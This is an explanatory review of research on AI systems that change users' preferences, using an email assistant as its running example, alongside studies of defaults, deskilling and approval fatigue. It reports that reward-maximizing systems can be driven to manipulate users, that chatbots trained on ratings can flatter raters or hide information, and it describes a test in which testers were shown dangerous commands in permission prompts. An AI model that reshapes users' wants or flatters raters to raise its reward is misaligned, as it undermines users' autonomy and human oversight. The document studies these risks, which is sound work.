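All of Carroll and colleagues' results come from simulated users. They built the simulation so that a long-horizon system would benefit from changing users' preferences, and they note that this won't be true of every real setting. They expect real preferences to depend on beliefs about the world as well as on the options users were recently shown, so learning how preferences change might take much more data, and more varied data. Ten choices are also a short history for studying delegation, where losing a skill may take months.

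In this method, a preference is whatever drives a user's choice at a given moment. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that this may miss what she wants in the long term. Even an accurate estimate would leave out a considered view that her choices don't reflect.

No later study appears to have run the whole method on real users. *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) offers evidence that preferences can move quickly. It found that people rated the same comics differently depending on the reading order. Some newer work replaces hand-written users with language models. In *SimUSER* (2025), 50 such users came to rate action and horror films higher after scrolling through a recommender that showed only those categories. This resembles the known human tendency to like what is familiar, but the paper calls for more validation.

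Outsiders studying a live platform have trouble getting the data. *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (2023) looked for signs of preference manipulation in Amazon's book recommendations, but had only a biased fraction of the data Amazon's system uses. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023) avoids this problem by comparing a bot that follows a user's actual viewing path with one that only follows recommendations. For heavily partisan users, the recommendations were more moderate than what the users watched. The comparison separates a user's taste from the recommender's influence at a given time, but since bots have no preferences, it can't show whether the recommender had shaped that taste earlier.

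Even an experiment on real users can leave the cause of a lasting change unclear. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studied 200,000 users of a Chinese video platform, half of whom were eligible for a single boosted video of a celebrity telling them to go to sleep. Late-night use rose in that group and was still higher eight weeks later. Luo and colleagues think this happened mainly because the recommender learned about users' existing tastes and served those tastes better, although they can't rule out that the users also changed somewhat. Similarly, if the email user delegates more after a month's trial, her preferences may have changed, or the assistant may have learned to write like her.

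## Which changes in preference count as unwanted

An induced change in preference isn't necessarily unwanted. People pick up new wants from teachers, friends and jobs all the time, and are often glad they did.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore those instructions and order fast food. It isn't obvious whether the assistant should follow her earlier or later instructions. The question is harder if the assistant helped change her mind, perhaps because it had learned in training that soothing her health worries satisfied her more than encouraging good habits did.

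### A user whose evaluations can change

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring its actions, normally with one fixed rule called the reward function. Carroll and colleagues instead use a separate reward function for each "cognitive state" the user could be in. A cognitive state includes anything that affects how she judges the system's actions, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each action can change her cognitive state as well as the outside world, so she may judge the same action differently later. They call this framework a dynamic reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP.

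In their simplest example, an AI system can turn a man into a conspiracy theorist. The same numbers work for a user who values writing her own email. If the assistant takes over the writing, she becomes someone who values handing it over. If it leaves the writing to her, she goes back to valuing it. The two versions of her score the assistant's actions like this:

| Who is judging | Assistant leaves the writing to her | Assistant takes over |
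|---|---|---|
| The user who values writing | 10 | −100 |
| The user who values handing it over | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the system maximizes her satisfaction as she feels it at each step. The first takeover scores -100, because she still values writing, and each later one scores 100. Over two steps, taking over totals 0 and leaving her alone totals 20. Over three steps, the totals are 100 and 30. The system therefore scores higher by changing her preferences whenever its planning horizon is longer than two steps.

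Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple settings in which a user whose preferences change can't change back. If her long-run average satisfaction would be higher after the change than it could be without the change, a system with a long enough horizon will cause it, however much she dislikes it at first.

Adding up the scores assumes that a point means the same to both versions of her. If the original user could raise her objection to −1,000, the system would need a horizon of 13 steps instead of three, but the changed user could then raise her own scores in reply. In another of their examples, both versions would prefer that the system do nothing. The original user scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0, while the changed user scores them at 25 and 20. Over ten steps, the system gets 50 points by leaving her alone and 185 by changing her and keeping her that way until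 the last step. It therefore changes her against the wishes of both versions, because the changed user scores both options higher.

The scores also don't determine whether a change is good. Carroll and colleagues attach the scores from the conspiracy example to a second story, in which Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge, but once she has exercised, she wants nudges, even for times when she is tired. Many people who would object to the conspiracy recommender would side with the trainer, yet the two cases are mathematically identical, so any rule that uses only the scores has to treat them alike. The email example could resemble either story, depending on whether the person cared about writing or found it a chore but had never thought of giving it up.

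### Eight objectives for an assistant

No behaviour is best for both versions of the email user, so a designer has to decide whose evaluation counts. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding. The table applies them to a user who initially values writing. It assumes a horizon of more than two steps, except for the myopic objective, whose horizon is always one step.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | What the assistant does | How the objective fails |
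|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The user at each moment | Takes over | Rewards changing her into someone easier to satisfy |
| Final | The user at the end, looking back | Takes over | Ignores all her earlier objections |
| Initial | The user at the start | Leaves the writing to her | Holds her to old wants, even bad ones |
| Natural shift | The user as she would have become without the system | Leaves the writing to her | Gives up on helping her to better wants than those |
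| Constrained real-time | The user at each moment, but her wants must develop as they would have without the system | Leaves the writing to her | May rule out most help |
| Myopic | The user now, for the next step only | Leaves the writing to her | Misses later harm and limits what the system can do |
| Privileged | One version of her that the designer picks | Depends on the pick | The designer may pick wrongly |
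| ParetoUD | Every version she could become | Leaves the writing to her | May permit only inaction |

Some of these objectives resemble current practice. Recommenders that maximize engagement over time come close to the real-time objective, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Standard training of chatbots on human ratings resembles the final objective, because raters judge a reply after reading it. A chatbot can earn a good rating by flattering the rater or hiding information. The penalized objective from the recommender simulations gives equal weight to real-time, initial and natural-shift evaluations.

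The initial objective gives the system no reason to change the standard it has to meet, but it can lock in whatever the user wanted when measurement began. Suppose a company starts measuring after a long free trial, when the user already values handing over her email. The assistant will then keep handling it. If she later rediscovers a liking for writing, the assistant will try to change her back, because only her wants at the start count. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking her again every few months may not help, because a locked-in user may repeat that she wants things to stay as they are.

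A system that follows the initial objective can also lead people to stop wanting what it helps them get. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. The system encourages him to become a poet and then to remain one, however miserable he is. Similarly, an assistant could keep handling all the email of a founder who has always dreamed of never touching her inbox, even if she finds after a month that she misses her customers.

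### Why changing the horizon is no cure

A short horizon prevents the takeover in the email example and stops a system from learning slow forms of influence. But it doesn't prevent influence that is rewarded immediately. A recommender that optimizes only for the next step will choose clickbait, because it gets a click today, although it leaves the reader disillusioned later. A recommender with a longer horizon may not, which is partly why YouTube explored longer horizons. Similarly, an assistant with a short horizon might answer a difficult client for the user because she is relieved today, although she loses the practice.

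If the lost practice eventually made her less satisfied, a longer horizon would make taking over less rewarding for the system. But it could also make it more rewarding to keep her dependent. In one example by Carroll and colleagues, changing the user increases the system's reward only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps. In another, it does so for every odd horizon but no even one. They don't expect real products to behave so strangely, but a designer who changes the horizon to remove one kind of influence may introduce another.

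Experiments by Krueger and colleagues showed that a system built to look one step ahead can still come to act for later gains. Retraining may have this effect too. For example, a video service might choose one recommendation at a time but score each by the length of the whole viewing session. If the service repeatedly deploys and retrains this system, the result may come close to that of long-term planning. The same could happen if an email company scored each automatic reply by whether the user renews her subscription.

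### When every version of the user must approve

ParetoUD is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. The "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability. A system's behaviour is unambiguously desirable if every version of the user who could come about likes it at least as much as inaction. Among the behaviours that pass this test, the designer picks one that can't be improved for any version without making it worse for another.

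This rule allows influence that every version of the email user would welcome. If they would all be glad to stop acknowledging receipts, the assistant may do it for them. But the version who values writing scores a takeover 110 points below being left alone, so no amount of later satisfaction can justify even one takeover. Every possible version of the user has this veto, even a very unlikely one. Inaction always passes because the rule uses it as the standard.

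In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) object that the rule would probably recommend inaction in many real situations. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest that if no helpful action satisfies the rule, designers should ask whether to build the system at all. They see a choice between being cautious, which may rule out useful help, and making a contestable judgement about which influence is acceptable. They are cautiously optimistic, because people help their friends acceptably without a theory of which wishes count when a friend's wishes change.

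### Testing rival standards on two users

Two hypothetical customers of the email company, Maya and Tom, both say yes when it asks whether they want to keep automatic replies. Maya used to spend half an hour a day confirming meetings and acknowledging documents. She is delighted that her assistant now does this, and she could take the job back tomorrow. Tom was proud of his letters to clients. After a year of automatic replies, he writes slowly and badly, and he says he would rather leave the letters to the assistant.

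**Trusting the present self.** The company could accept both answers, because Maya and Tom have to live with the decision and overruling them would be paternalistic. For Maya, this is plainly right. It may also be right about what Tom's assistant should do tomorrow morning, since turning it off would leave his clients with poor replies. But it is a bad way to judge the assistant's past year with Tom, because the assistant helped produce the answer used to judge it. A company that trained its assistant to get such answers would be using the real-time objective.

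Kanwal and Tran propose a condition called reflective endorsement. At the end of a period, the company asks a person how dissatisfied they are with what happened, compared with other courses that were readily available. Maya would endorse her year, but Tom might not if the company asked whether he would have preferred an assistant that only suggested edits. This is a better question than whether he wants to keep the feature, because it makes him consider an alternative he never had.

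However, the Tom who reflects has had a year of automatic replies. If he has stopped caring about letters, he may endorse the year for that reason, and the final objective has the same weakness. Some philosophers appeal instead to an ideal observer who is fully informed, impartial and calm. Carroll and colleagues doubt that anybody can reach that state, so a company couldn't collect such an observer's opinion.

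Kanwal and Tran also want to limit how much and how quickly a system changes people. At each step, they measure the distance between a person's expected preferences under the system and those under a baseline. The sum must stay within a budget, and no single distance may exceed a cap.

Suppose the assistant permanently raises the chance that a user delegates a message from 30 to 40 percent. The distance from the baseline is then 0.1 every month, so the assistant would exceed a budget of 1 in the eleventh month, although the user hasn't changed since the first. A lasting change therefore uses up the budget even if the user welcomes it. The cap is meant to limit how fast preferences change, but as defined it limits their distance from the baseline, so it allows a sudden jump if the jump is small enough.

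Maya went from writing all her routine replies to writing none within a week, so she might well exceed both limits. Tom's preferences could shift slowly enough to stay within them, and he could lose much of his skill before his preferences moved at all. Another of Kanwal and Tran's conditions fits him better. When a system is unsure what somebody wants, it should preserve that person's options and ability to shape the future.

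The baseline also matters a great deal. Kanwal and Tran suggest that a human tutor might be the right comparison for an educational system, and they acknowledge that choosing baselines and limits involves value judgements. If the baseline for Tom is a human secretary, he might have got out of practice with a secretary too, in which case the assistant's measured influence would be small. Bounds are useful for deciding which cases to examine, but not for separating good changes from bad ones.

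We can judge a change in preference by how it comes about, which is the focus of Nora Ammann's work on legitimate value change. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that values are malleable, that only some changes in them are legitimate, and that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones. One way to tell the two apart is to ask how much the person steered the change and whether she could have slowed, stopped or redirected it.

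If Maya turned the feature on herself and can turn it off, her change in preference is legitimate. An assistant would be at fault if it kept giving her receipts to acknowledge in order to keep her preferences from changing. Tom's case looks worse if the company switched on automatic replies because of a forecast, didn't mention the risk to his writing, and he discovered it only once going back had become hard. If he had knowingly accepted that risk, the same loss might be legitimate.

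The process that changes a preference doesn't fully determine whether the change is unwanted. If the company had switched on Maya's feature without asking, it would have treated her badly, but she would have lost nothing she cares about. Tom could have given informed consent and still been unable to imagine what losing the skill would be like.

**Wants that fit reduced options are suspect.** In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster described such wants as adaptive preferences. The title comes from the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Tom may be doing the same if he now says that personal letters were always a waste of time. Maya's satisfaction isn't suspect in this way, because she can still do what she gave up.

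This standard separates the two users well, but it can be unfair to Tom. He may value good letters as much as ever and delegate them only because his own have become worse. Adapting to a loss is also often sensible. Somebody who can no longer run may come to love swimming, and it would be odd to tell her that she doesn't really enjoy it. In *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009), the philosopher Donald Bruckner argues that many such preferences are rational and worth pursuing, particularly when the person endorses them. But endorsement depends on reflection, which raises the same difficulty about who is reflecting.

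The best case for calling Tom's change unwanted therefore rests on facts that an estimate of his preferences leaves out. He lost an ability he valued and can't easily get it back, and he didn't knowingly accept that risk. None of this is true of Maya. A company could check each of these facts without first deciding which version of Tom is the real one.

### Ceding control while the AI does as it is told

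Even if every assistant did what its user currently intends, people might collectively give up more control than any of them meant to. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions isn't enough to prevent this.

The paper argues that economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people influence them deliberately, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy. These institutions also depend on human work and thought, which gives them a reason to keep people educated, cooperative and able to spend. If AI can do the work better or more cheaply, that reason weakens. The paper gives the example of states that live on oil revenue, which need less from their citizens and can become less responsive to them.

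All of this can happen while AI systems follow instructions. A firm hands decisions to AI because its competitors do, and the system makes those decisions as requested. People stop learning skills that they expect AI to take over, which makes AI more likely to take them over. Kulveit and colleagues call this anticipatory disinvestment, and it resembles the email user's self-fulfilling forecast, but across a whole labour market.

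The same thing could happen with email. Each person who turns on automatic replies intends only to save time. But clients get used to an answer within minutes, and people who write their own replies begin to lose business, so they turn on automatic replies too. Nobody chose to make writing one's own email a luxury, and it happened without any assistant misreading an instruction.

The strongest reply is that this argument interprets intent too narrowly, because most people also intend to keep running their own affairs. An assistant that followed that intention would tell Tom that his writing was getting worse, and would ask before taking on more. People who understood what they were losing could also act together, by demanding laws or refusing to buy.

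Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, supports the second half of this reply, although he criticizes gradual scenarios in general rather than the point about intent. He argues that these scenarios include feedback that makes the risks worse but leave out feedback that would slow them down, in which people interpret what is happening to them, organize, and resist when they feel pushed. He borrows an image from a history of military technology, in which an invention opens a door but people decide whether to go through it.

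This reply refutes the claim that obedient assistants must lead to a loss of control, but they still could. Someone who has been warned has little reason to stop delegating if her competitors continue, because she would lose clients without changing the outcome. Collective action might solve that problem, but Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that profit from replacing people to use their money to influence policy and public opinion. Using the state to protect people's incomes would create another problem, because citizens would then depend more on the state while it depended less on their taxes.

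Jedlička doesn't promise a smooth correction either, since he thinks the expectation of very advanced AI could set off abrupt social conflict. Both papers rely mostly on mechanisms and historical comparisons, and Jedlička describes his comparisons as mainly heuristic. Part of the disagreement is about whether people who notice they are losing an ability they value take the work back, and how much they lose by doing so while others keep delegating. Evidence about individual users could test this part.

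## Experiments on defaults, skill and attention

Researchers have run experiments with people that test parts of the process by which a forecast could change what someone wants, though separately and mostly in settings other than delegation. In some they randomly vary a default, in others they give people AI help and then take it away, and in one they slipped a dangerous request in among harmless ones. Random assignment matters because people who delegate heavily may have differed from others before they ever used an assistant.

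### How far defaults move choices

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 datasets covering 73,675 people. Each dataset compared an opt-out design, where an option applies unless the person declines it, with an opt-in design, where it applies only if the person asks for it. The default moved choices by 0.68 standard deviations on average (95 percent confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). For yes-or-no choices, making an option the default raised the share of people who ended up with it by an average of 27 percentage points. The gap in the organ donation experiment described earlier was 40 points, well above that average.

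The average is a poor guide to any single case. The effect was clearly positive in 46 datasets, uncertain in ten and reversed in two. About 98 percent of the variation reflected real differences between studies rather than chance. Jachimowicz and colleagues also checked whether weak results had gone unpublished and concluded that, if anything, large effects were missing from the literature.

Two coders also rated how strongly each study's design would trigger the three reasons for keeping a default: effort, implied advice, and the default's role as a reference point. Defaults had larger effects when they looked like advice and when they looked like the status quo, although the second result weakened under a stricter calculation. Effort made no detectable difference.

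Effort may still matter, because few of the studies deliberately varied it. None of the pooled experiments tested anything comparable to Chile's switch from a tick box to a notarized statement for refusing organ donation. The ratings were also rough, because coders had to infer from each study's design what participants were probably thinking. Most of the variation remained unexplained after Jachimowicz and colleagues accounted for everything they measured.

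Users could take a personalized default more seriously as advice than an ordinary one. If the email company tells a user that it chose automatic replies "based on how you work", she may think it knows something about her. She may also find this creepy, and Jachimowicz and colleagues cite an experiment in which defaults worked less well on people who distrusted whoever had set them. The reference point is harder to predict, because writing her own email is the user's status quo on the first day but no longer is a year later.

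Defaults also seem to work best on people in a hurry. *The Limits of Defaults* (White and colleagues, 2021) reports four experiments, one with a nationally representative sample, in which short decision times increased the advantage of a default that favoured taking an action. With longer decision times, the advantage was trivial or absent. Someone who is asked about automatic replies while trying to answer a client will probably decide quickly. The default might influence her answer much less if the company asked her on a quiet afternoon.

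The pooled effect is the difference between choices people made under two defaults. It doesn't show what they would have chosen after the default was removed, so we can't use it to distinguish inertia from a change in what they wanted.

### Showing people a prediction

Seeing a forecast can influence people even when it doesn't set a default. Adomavicius and colleagues ran three laboratory experiments on this in *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013). In two of them, people saw a recommender's predicted rating for a television programme before giving their own rating right after watching. Their ratings moved towards the prediction, an effect called anchoring. The effect was linear, so a prediction twice as far off moved ratings about twice as far.

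A recommender that learns from these ratings is therefore learning partly from its own predictions. But linear anchoring is a fairly weak form of feedback, because the viewer's own taste pulls each rating back and the original error fades. Suppose a viewer would give a programme 3 stars without any prompting, and each star of error in the prediction moves her rating by 0.3 stars (an invented figure). If the recommender predicts 4, she gives 3.3. If it then predicts 3.3 for a similar programme, she gives 3.09, and after that about 3.03.

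The error would last if the inflated rating also changed her taste, perhaps because the recommender showed her more programmes of that kind and she grew fond of them. Ratings collected immediately after viewing can't show whether this happens. They also can't fully establish whether she enjoyed the programme more, since she might have changed only the number she reported.

If a company tells the email user "we think you'd like us to handle 80 percent of this" before surveying her on how much she wants it to handle, her answer will probably be closer to 80 percent than if it had asked first.

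### Paying people to try another search engine

Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, designed a field experiment to find out how much people stay with Google because they prefer it, rather than from inertia or ignorance of the alternative. In spring 2024, they recruited desktop users in the United States who installed a browser extension that recorded their searches for two months. Of the 1,461 people who stayed to the end, 96 percent had been using Google.

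The researchers randomly assigned these Google users to different treatments. One group made an active choice of search engine, with help changing the setting if they wanted it. The researchers offered another group $10 to make Microsoft's Bing their default for two days, after which nobody reminded them to change back. They offered a third group $1, $10 or $25 to use Bing for two weeks, after which the group made an active choice.

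| Treatment of Google users | People | Bing's share of searches late in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| None (unrelated instructions about bookmarks) | 52 | about 1% |
| Active choice at the start | 149 | 2.5% |
| Offer of two paid weeks on Bing, then active choice | 385 | 22% |
| Offer of two paid days on Bing, then no reminder | 136 | 40% |

The shares include people who turned down the money. Among the 81 percent who accepted the two-day offer, Bing's share was 66 percent after one week and still 46 percent after two months.

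These groups come close to separating the four explanations of a forecast that came true. Hardly any Google users chose Bing when first asked, so hardly any had already wanted it. Many more chose it after using it for two weeks, and inertia can't easily explain that because they had to make an active choice. The group that wasn't given a second choice stayed with Bing at nearly twice the rate, and inertia probably explains much of that difference. When Allcott and colleagues asked people in this group why they were still using Bing, 38 percent said they preferred it, and 42 percent said they had forgotten to change back or that it was too much effort.

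The choice of people who picked Bing after two weeks is harder to explain. In an exit survey that let them give more than one reason, 66 percent said Bing was better than they had expected, which sounds like learning. But 57 percent said they had got used to it, which could be a new want that the trial created. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge both readings, along with the possibility that people had become less used to Google. They model both learning and familiarity as an increase in how much people value Bing, because the two have similar effects on market shares.

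Two further results are relevant, but neither is decisive. For some participants, the extension reversed the order of Bing's results on every page without their knowledge. They rated Bing lower than other participants did, but its share of their searches fell by only 3.4 percentage points, which could be chance, though the data are also compatible with a fall of about 9 points. So how relevant people found the results may not be why they stayed. But familiarity alone doesn't seem to explain it either, because it should also have won over Bing users who were paid to try Google for two weeks. Google's share among them afterwards was 16 percent, compared with 18 percent among Bing users who had simply made an active choice. The two groups together included only 65 Bing users, and many of them probably knew Google well already.

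The experiment also shows how a small change in what people want can produce a large change in what they do. An offer of $1 raised Bing's share to 31 percent during the paid period, so many people must have been nearly indifferent. Allcott and colleagues estimate that before trying Bing, the median user of Google's Chrome browser would have needed $3.20 to use it for two weeks, and afterwards $2.99. That 21-cent difference is too small to suggest that people's values changed much. If many email users are about as indifferent between automatic replies and being asked first, a large rise in delegation might reflect an equally small change in what they want.

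Search is a helpful comparison because delegating to an assistant can erode a skill, while switching search engines doesn't. Deskilling can't explain why people stayed, since someone who searches with Bing for two months does the same work as she would with Google and doesn't forget how to use Google. Two days of a different default, with payment to accept it, raised a rival's share from about 1 to 40 percent through learning, familiarity and inertia. If 40 percent of users keep a delegation default for two months, that figure alone gives a company no reason to think they have become unable to do without it.

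Allcott and colleagues also simulated what would happen if every browser started with Bing and later required users to choose a search engine. Google's share would fall by 15 percentage points, and users would be about as well off as before. If Bing remained the default, the average user would lose the equivalent of $73 a year, because many people who strongly prefer Google would never switch back. A trial followed by a required choice therefore looks attractive for assistants too, although the trial may also change how well the user can work without the assistant.

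### Performance after AI help ends

Researchers have given people AI help, then removed it and tested what they could do alone. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* reports three such trials with 1,222 people in total. Participants solved fraction problems or answered questions about a text, and some, chosen at random, had an AI assistant in a sidebar. In the fraction trials, the assistant already had the solution to each problem, so participants could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone.

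| Trial | People analysed | Solved alone (after AI / control) | Skipped (after AI / control) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first trial | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, second trial | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The first trial probably exaggerates the harm. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but a weak participant with AI could avoid exclusion by copying answers. In all, they excluded 43 people from the control group and only 6 from the AI group. In the second trial, they screened everyone with an easy test beforehand, and the gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6.

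The skip rates are a closer measure of what people want. Wrong answers had no penalty and pay didn't depend on the score, so anyone who skipped was choosing not to try. The difference in skip rates was statistically significant in the first fraction trial and in the reading trial, but not in the larger second trial.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* suggests that after watching an AI system finish a task in seconds, people may judge their own work to be slower and more laborious than before. Handing over the next task would then look more attractive, and doing so would strengthen the impression. A user could come to want more help without losing any skill. The trials don't test this explanation, because participants couldn't hand anything over in the final stage.

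*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) found that programmers learned less about a new code library when they could use an AI assistant. The study gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a library none of them had used before. Half could consult an AI assistant able to write the full solution. Immediately afterwards, everyone took a quiz without AI. According to Anthropic, where Tamkin works, the AI group averaged 50 percent and the others 67 percent. The difference was 0.74 standard deviations. The gap was widest for questions about finding errors in code, perhaps because programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them. The AI group didn't finish the tasks significantly faster.

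Other trials found no loss, and one found a gain. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay under supervision, with or without AI. Those with AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a test they took afterwards without it, and a smaller advantage remained a week later. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, reviews a trial with 117 people in which ChatGPT improved essays but made no detectable difference to what the writers learned. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites work by Karny and colleagues in which AI helped people at the time but had no detectable effect on their skill afterwards.

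A null result in a small trial doesn't rule out a modest loss. But Contractor and Reyes found a gain, so AI help doesn't always make people worse at working alone.

### Ways of using AI that preserved learning

The mixed results may come from differences in what people asked AI to do. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of their participants' screens and sorted those in the AI group by how they had used the assistant:

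| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly check and fix code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code along with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

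The two programmers with the highest average let the AI write code, as the full delegators did, but then questioned it about the result. They were learning, while the full delegators mostly weren't. A log that recorded only how much of the code came from AI would not distinguish the two groups, so a forecast based on it would predict that they want the same thing.

These groups are tiny, and the participants chose how to use the assistant, so the two who asked follow-up questions may have been stronger or more curious programmers to begin with. Participants also chose how to use the AI in the second fraction trial, where 61 percent of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers and 27 percent said they had asked for hints or clarification. Those who mainly asked for answers solved 65 percent of the problems afterwards, and those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76 percent,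 compared with 77 percent in the control group. All of them had done about equally well on the easy test at the start, which makes a difference in ability less likely but doesn't exclude a difference in effort. In the trial by Contractor and Reyes, too, the gains lasted among students who used AI as a tutor and faded among those who had it write for them.

Researchers can avoid the problem by randomizing the assistant's design. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues did this with nearly a thousand high-school mathematics students in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024). One group had an ordinary chatbot, and another had a version that gave hints instead of solutions. According to Fan's summary, the ordinary chatbot raised scores on practice problems by 48 percent, but those students later scored 17 percent lower than the control group on an exam without AI. The hint-giving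 version raised practice scores by 127 percent, with no detectable loss on the exam. Both versions used the same underlying model, so a company could switch to hints without training a new one.

Fan also describes a trial closer to email, in which 968 people practised empathic communication while an AI system evaluated and guided their attempts. They improved by about one standard deviation on most measures. An email assistant that commented on a user's drafts would resemble this system more than one that wrote her replies would. But it would save her much less time, and she presumably wanted an assistant to save time.

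Fan's conclusion is cautious. Outcomes seem to depend on who does the thinking, but researchers have randomized only access to AI and the design of the assistant. The design doesn't determine who does the thinking, because students can read hints passively or study a complete answer carefully.

### Making help cheaper

Delegation defaults change how much effort it takes to get help, and one trial comes close to varying that effort directly. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) had 124 people solve puzzles by putting six objects in order according to logical clues. Participants first solved some puzzles alone, then worked for 20 minutes in which two groups could request help and a third could not, then solved more puzzles alone. Each request revealed the correct position of one object and deducted 0.1 points in one group and 0.18 in the other.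 A solved puzzle earned one point.

People asked for help an average of 6.7 times when it was cheap and 3.3 times when it was expensive. The difference is unsurprising, but the evidence for it is weak because it passes only a lenient statistical test. Of the 82 people who could ask for help, 33 never did.

In the final puzzles, the three groups placed about the same number of objects correctly, but the group that had been given cheap help took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 87 for the group given expensive help and 92 for the group given none. Measuring only accuracy would have missed this difference. Similarly, the email user might take longer to write a letter to a client, which would give her a reason to keep delegating even if nobody could see any decline in her letters.

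After accounting for initial ability, Wu, Belem and colleagues found that people who spent more of their time working before asking for help improved more, while how often they asked made no clear difference. Participants again chose for themselves how much to work independently. Their results with help also overstated what they could do without it, so a company that judged its users' skill from assisted work would tend to overestimate it.

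### Missed learning and lost skill

Most of these trials gave people something new to learn, such as an unfamiliar code library or essay topic. Fan distinguishes people who are still forming a skill from those who already have it and use AI to apply it. The email user belongs to the second group because she has written to clients for years. The worry is that she will get worse at it.

Huang and Vishnoi's model has separate terms for learning and forgetting. A programmer who hands over half an hour's work misses a chance to learn but has almost no time to forget anything. The trials therefore provide some evidence about the learning term but very little about Δ, the strength of forgetting, which helps determine how quickly a practised writer would lose her skill. The fraction trials used a skill that most adults already have, but they lasted only about 15 minutes. The drop in performance could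 easily have occurred because the control group had just worked through about a dozen similar problems and many people in the AI group hadn't.

A few trials waited longer before testing. Besides the one-week test by Contractor and Reyes, Fan reviews a trial by Barcaui (2025) with 120 people. Those who had studied with unrestricted use of a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than the control group on a surprise test 45 days later. The difference lasted, but the test covered material studied during the trial, so it shows that they had learned or retained less new material. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* similarly argues that several of the best-known trials do not by themselves establish durable skill loss.

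Evidence about experienced people is mostly observational. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* cites a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of doctors who perform colonoscopies, and notes that most earlier evidence of this kind is correlational. So for now, the experiments give more reason to worry about a new employee who has never written to an angry client than about someone who has written hundreds of those letters.

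### Attention during a long session

Skill is of little use in checking an assistant's work if the user has stopped looking. In August 2026, Anthropic published a test of this, along with its decision to make Auto mode the default in Claude Code. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a practice environment, where the AI system asked permission before it acted. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what, and approving the request did no damage.

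Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands, regardless of session length.

The decline fits habituation, but the number of earlier requests may not fully explain it. Unless the researchers chose at random when the command appeared, testers who had already dealt with 50 requests may have included more people who had been clicking quickly from the start. Fatigue also explains only a small part of the failures. If all 1,053 testers had done as well as those who saw the command early, about 179 would have refused it instead of 143, and more than 870 would still have let it through. Some may not have recognised the danger. Others may already have had a habit of approving requests, or cared little about a project that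 wasn't theirs.

The result may not carry over well to ordinary work. People who know they are being evaluated may be more careful than usual, and people with nothing at stake may be less careful. Anthropic also used the study to justify a change to its own product. But even if ordinary users are several times as attentive as these testers, their approval doesn't reliably show that they have read what they approved.

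Salerno and colleagues warn against reading repeated approval as a preference, and their warning applies here too. The 910 testers who let the command through left the same record as people who wanted it to run, and high approval rates in real use may not reflect preferences either.

Inattention at the end of a long session is also not the same as a lasting change in wants. A tester who approves the fiftieth request without reading it may still want the system to ask, and may read carefully again the next morning. The study tested neither possibility, because it had no second session and didn't measure how much the testers wanted to delegate. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, a third of the practitioners said they had become less careful over time, which suggests that some of the decline does carry over, but this is self-reported. Chiatti and colleagues did ask about wants, and the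 rise in intended delegation remained when they allowed for differences between the seven videos, though fatigue could still have caused it.

### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that randomly assigns people a delegation default based on a forecast, later removes it, and records how much they then choose to delegate. Some studies come close in some respects. In a study by Long and colleagues, users rated how much they relied on an agent that adapted to them, and the rating rose from 4.90 to 5.75 on a seven-point scale. But everybody used the same agent, and nobody had to choose again after losing it.

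Wu, Belem and colleagues randomized the cost of help and then took the help away. They could have offered it again at the end, at the same price for everyone. If the people who had been offered cheap help earlier then bought more of it than the others, that would have shown that the low price created some of their demand.

An equivalent experiment on forecast-based defaults would run the comparison between the email user and her twin on real people. Researchers would give the default to a random selection of people, including some predicted to refuse it, and later have everyone make an active choice.

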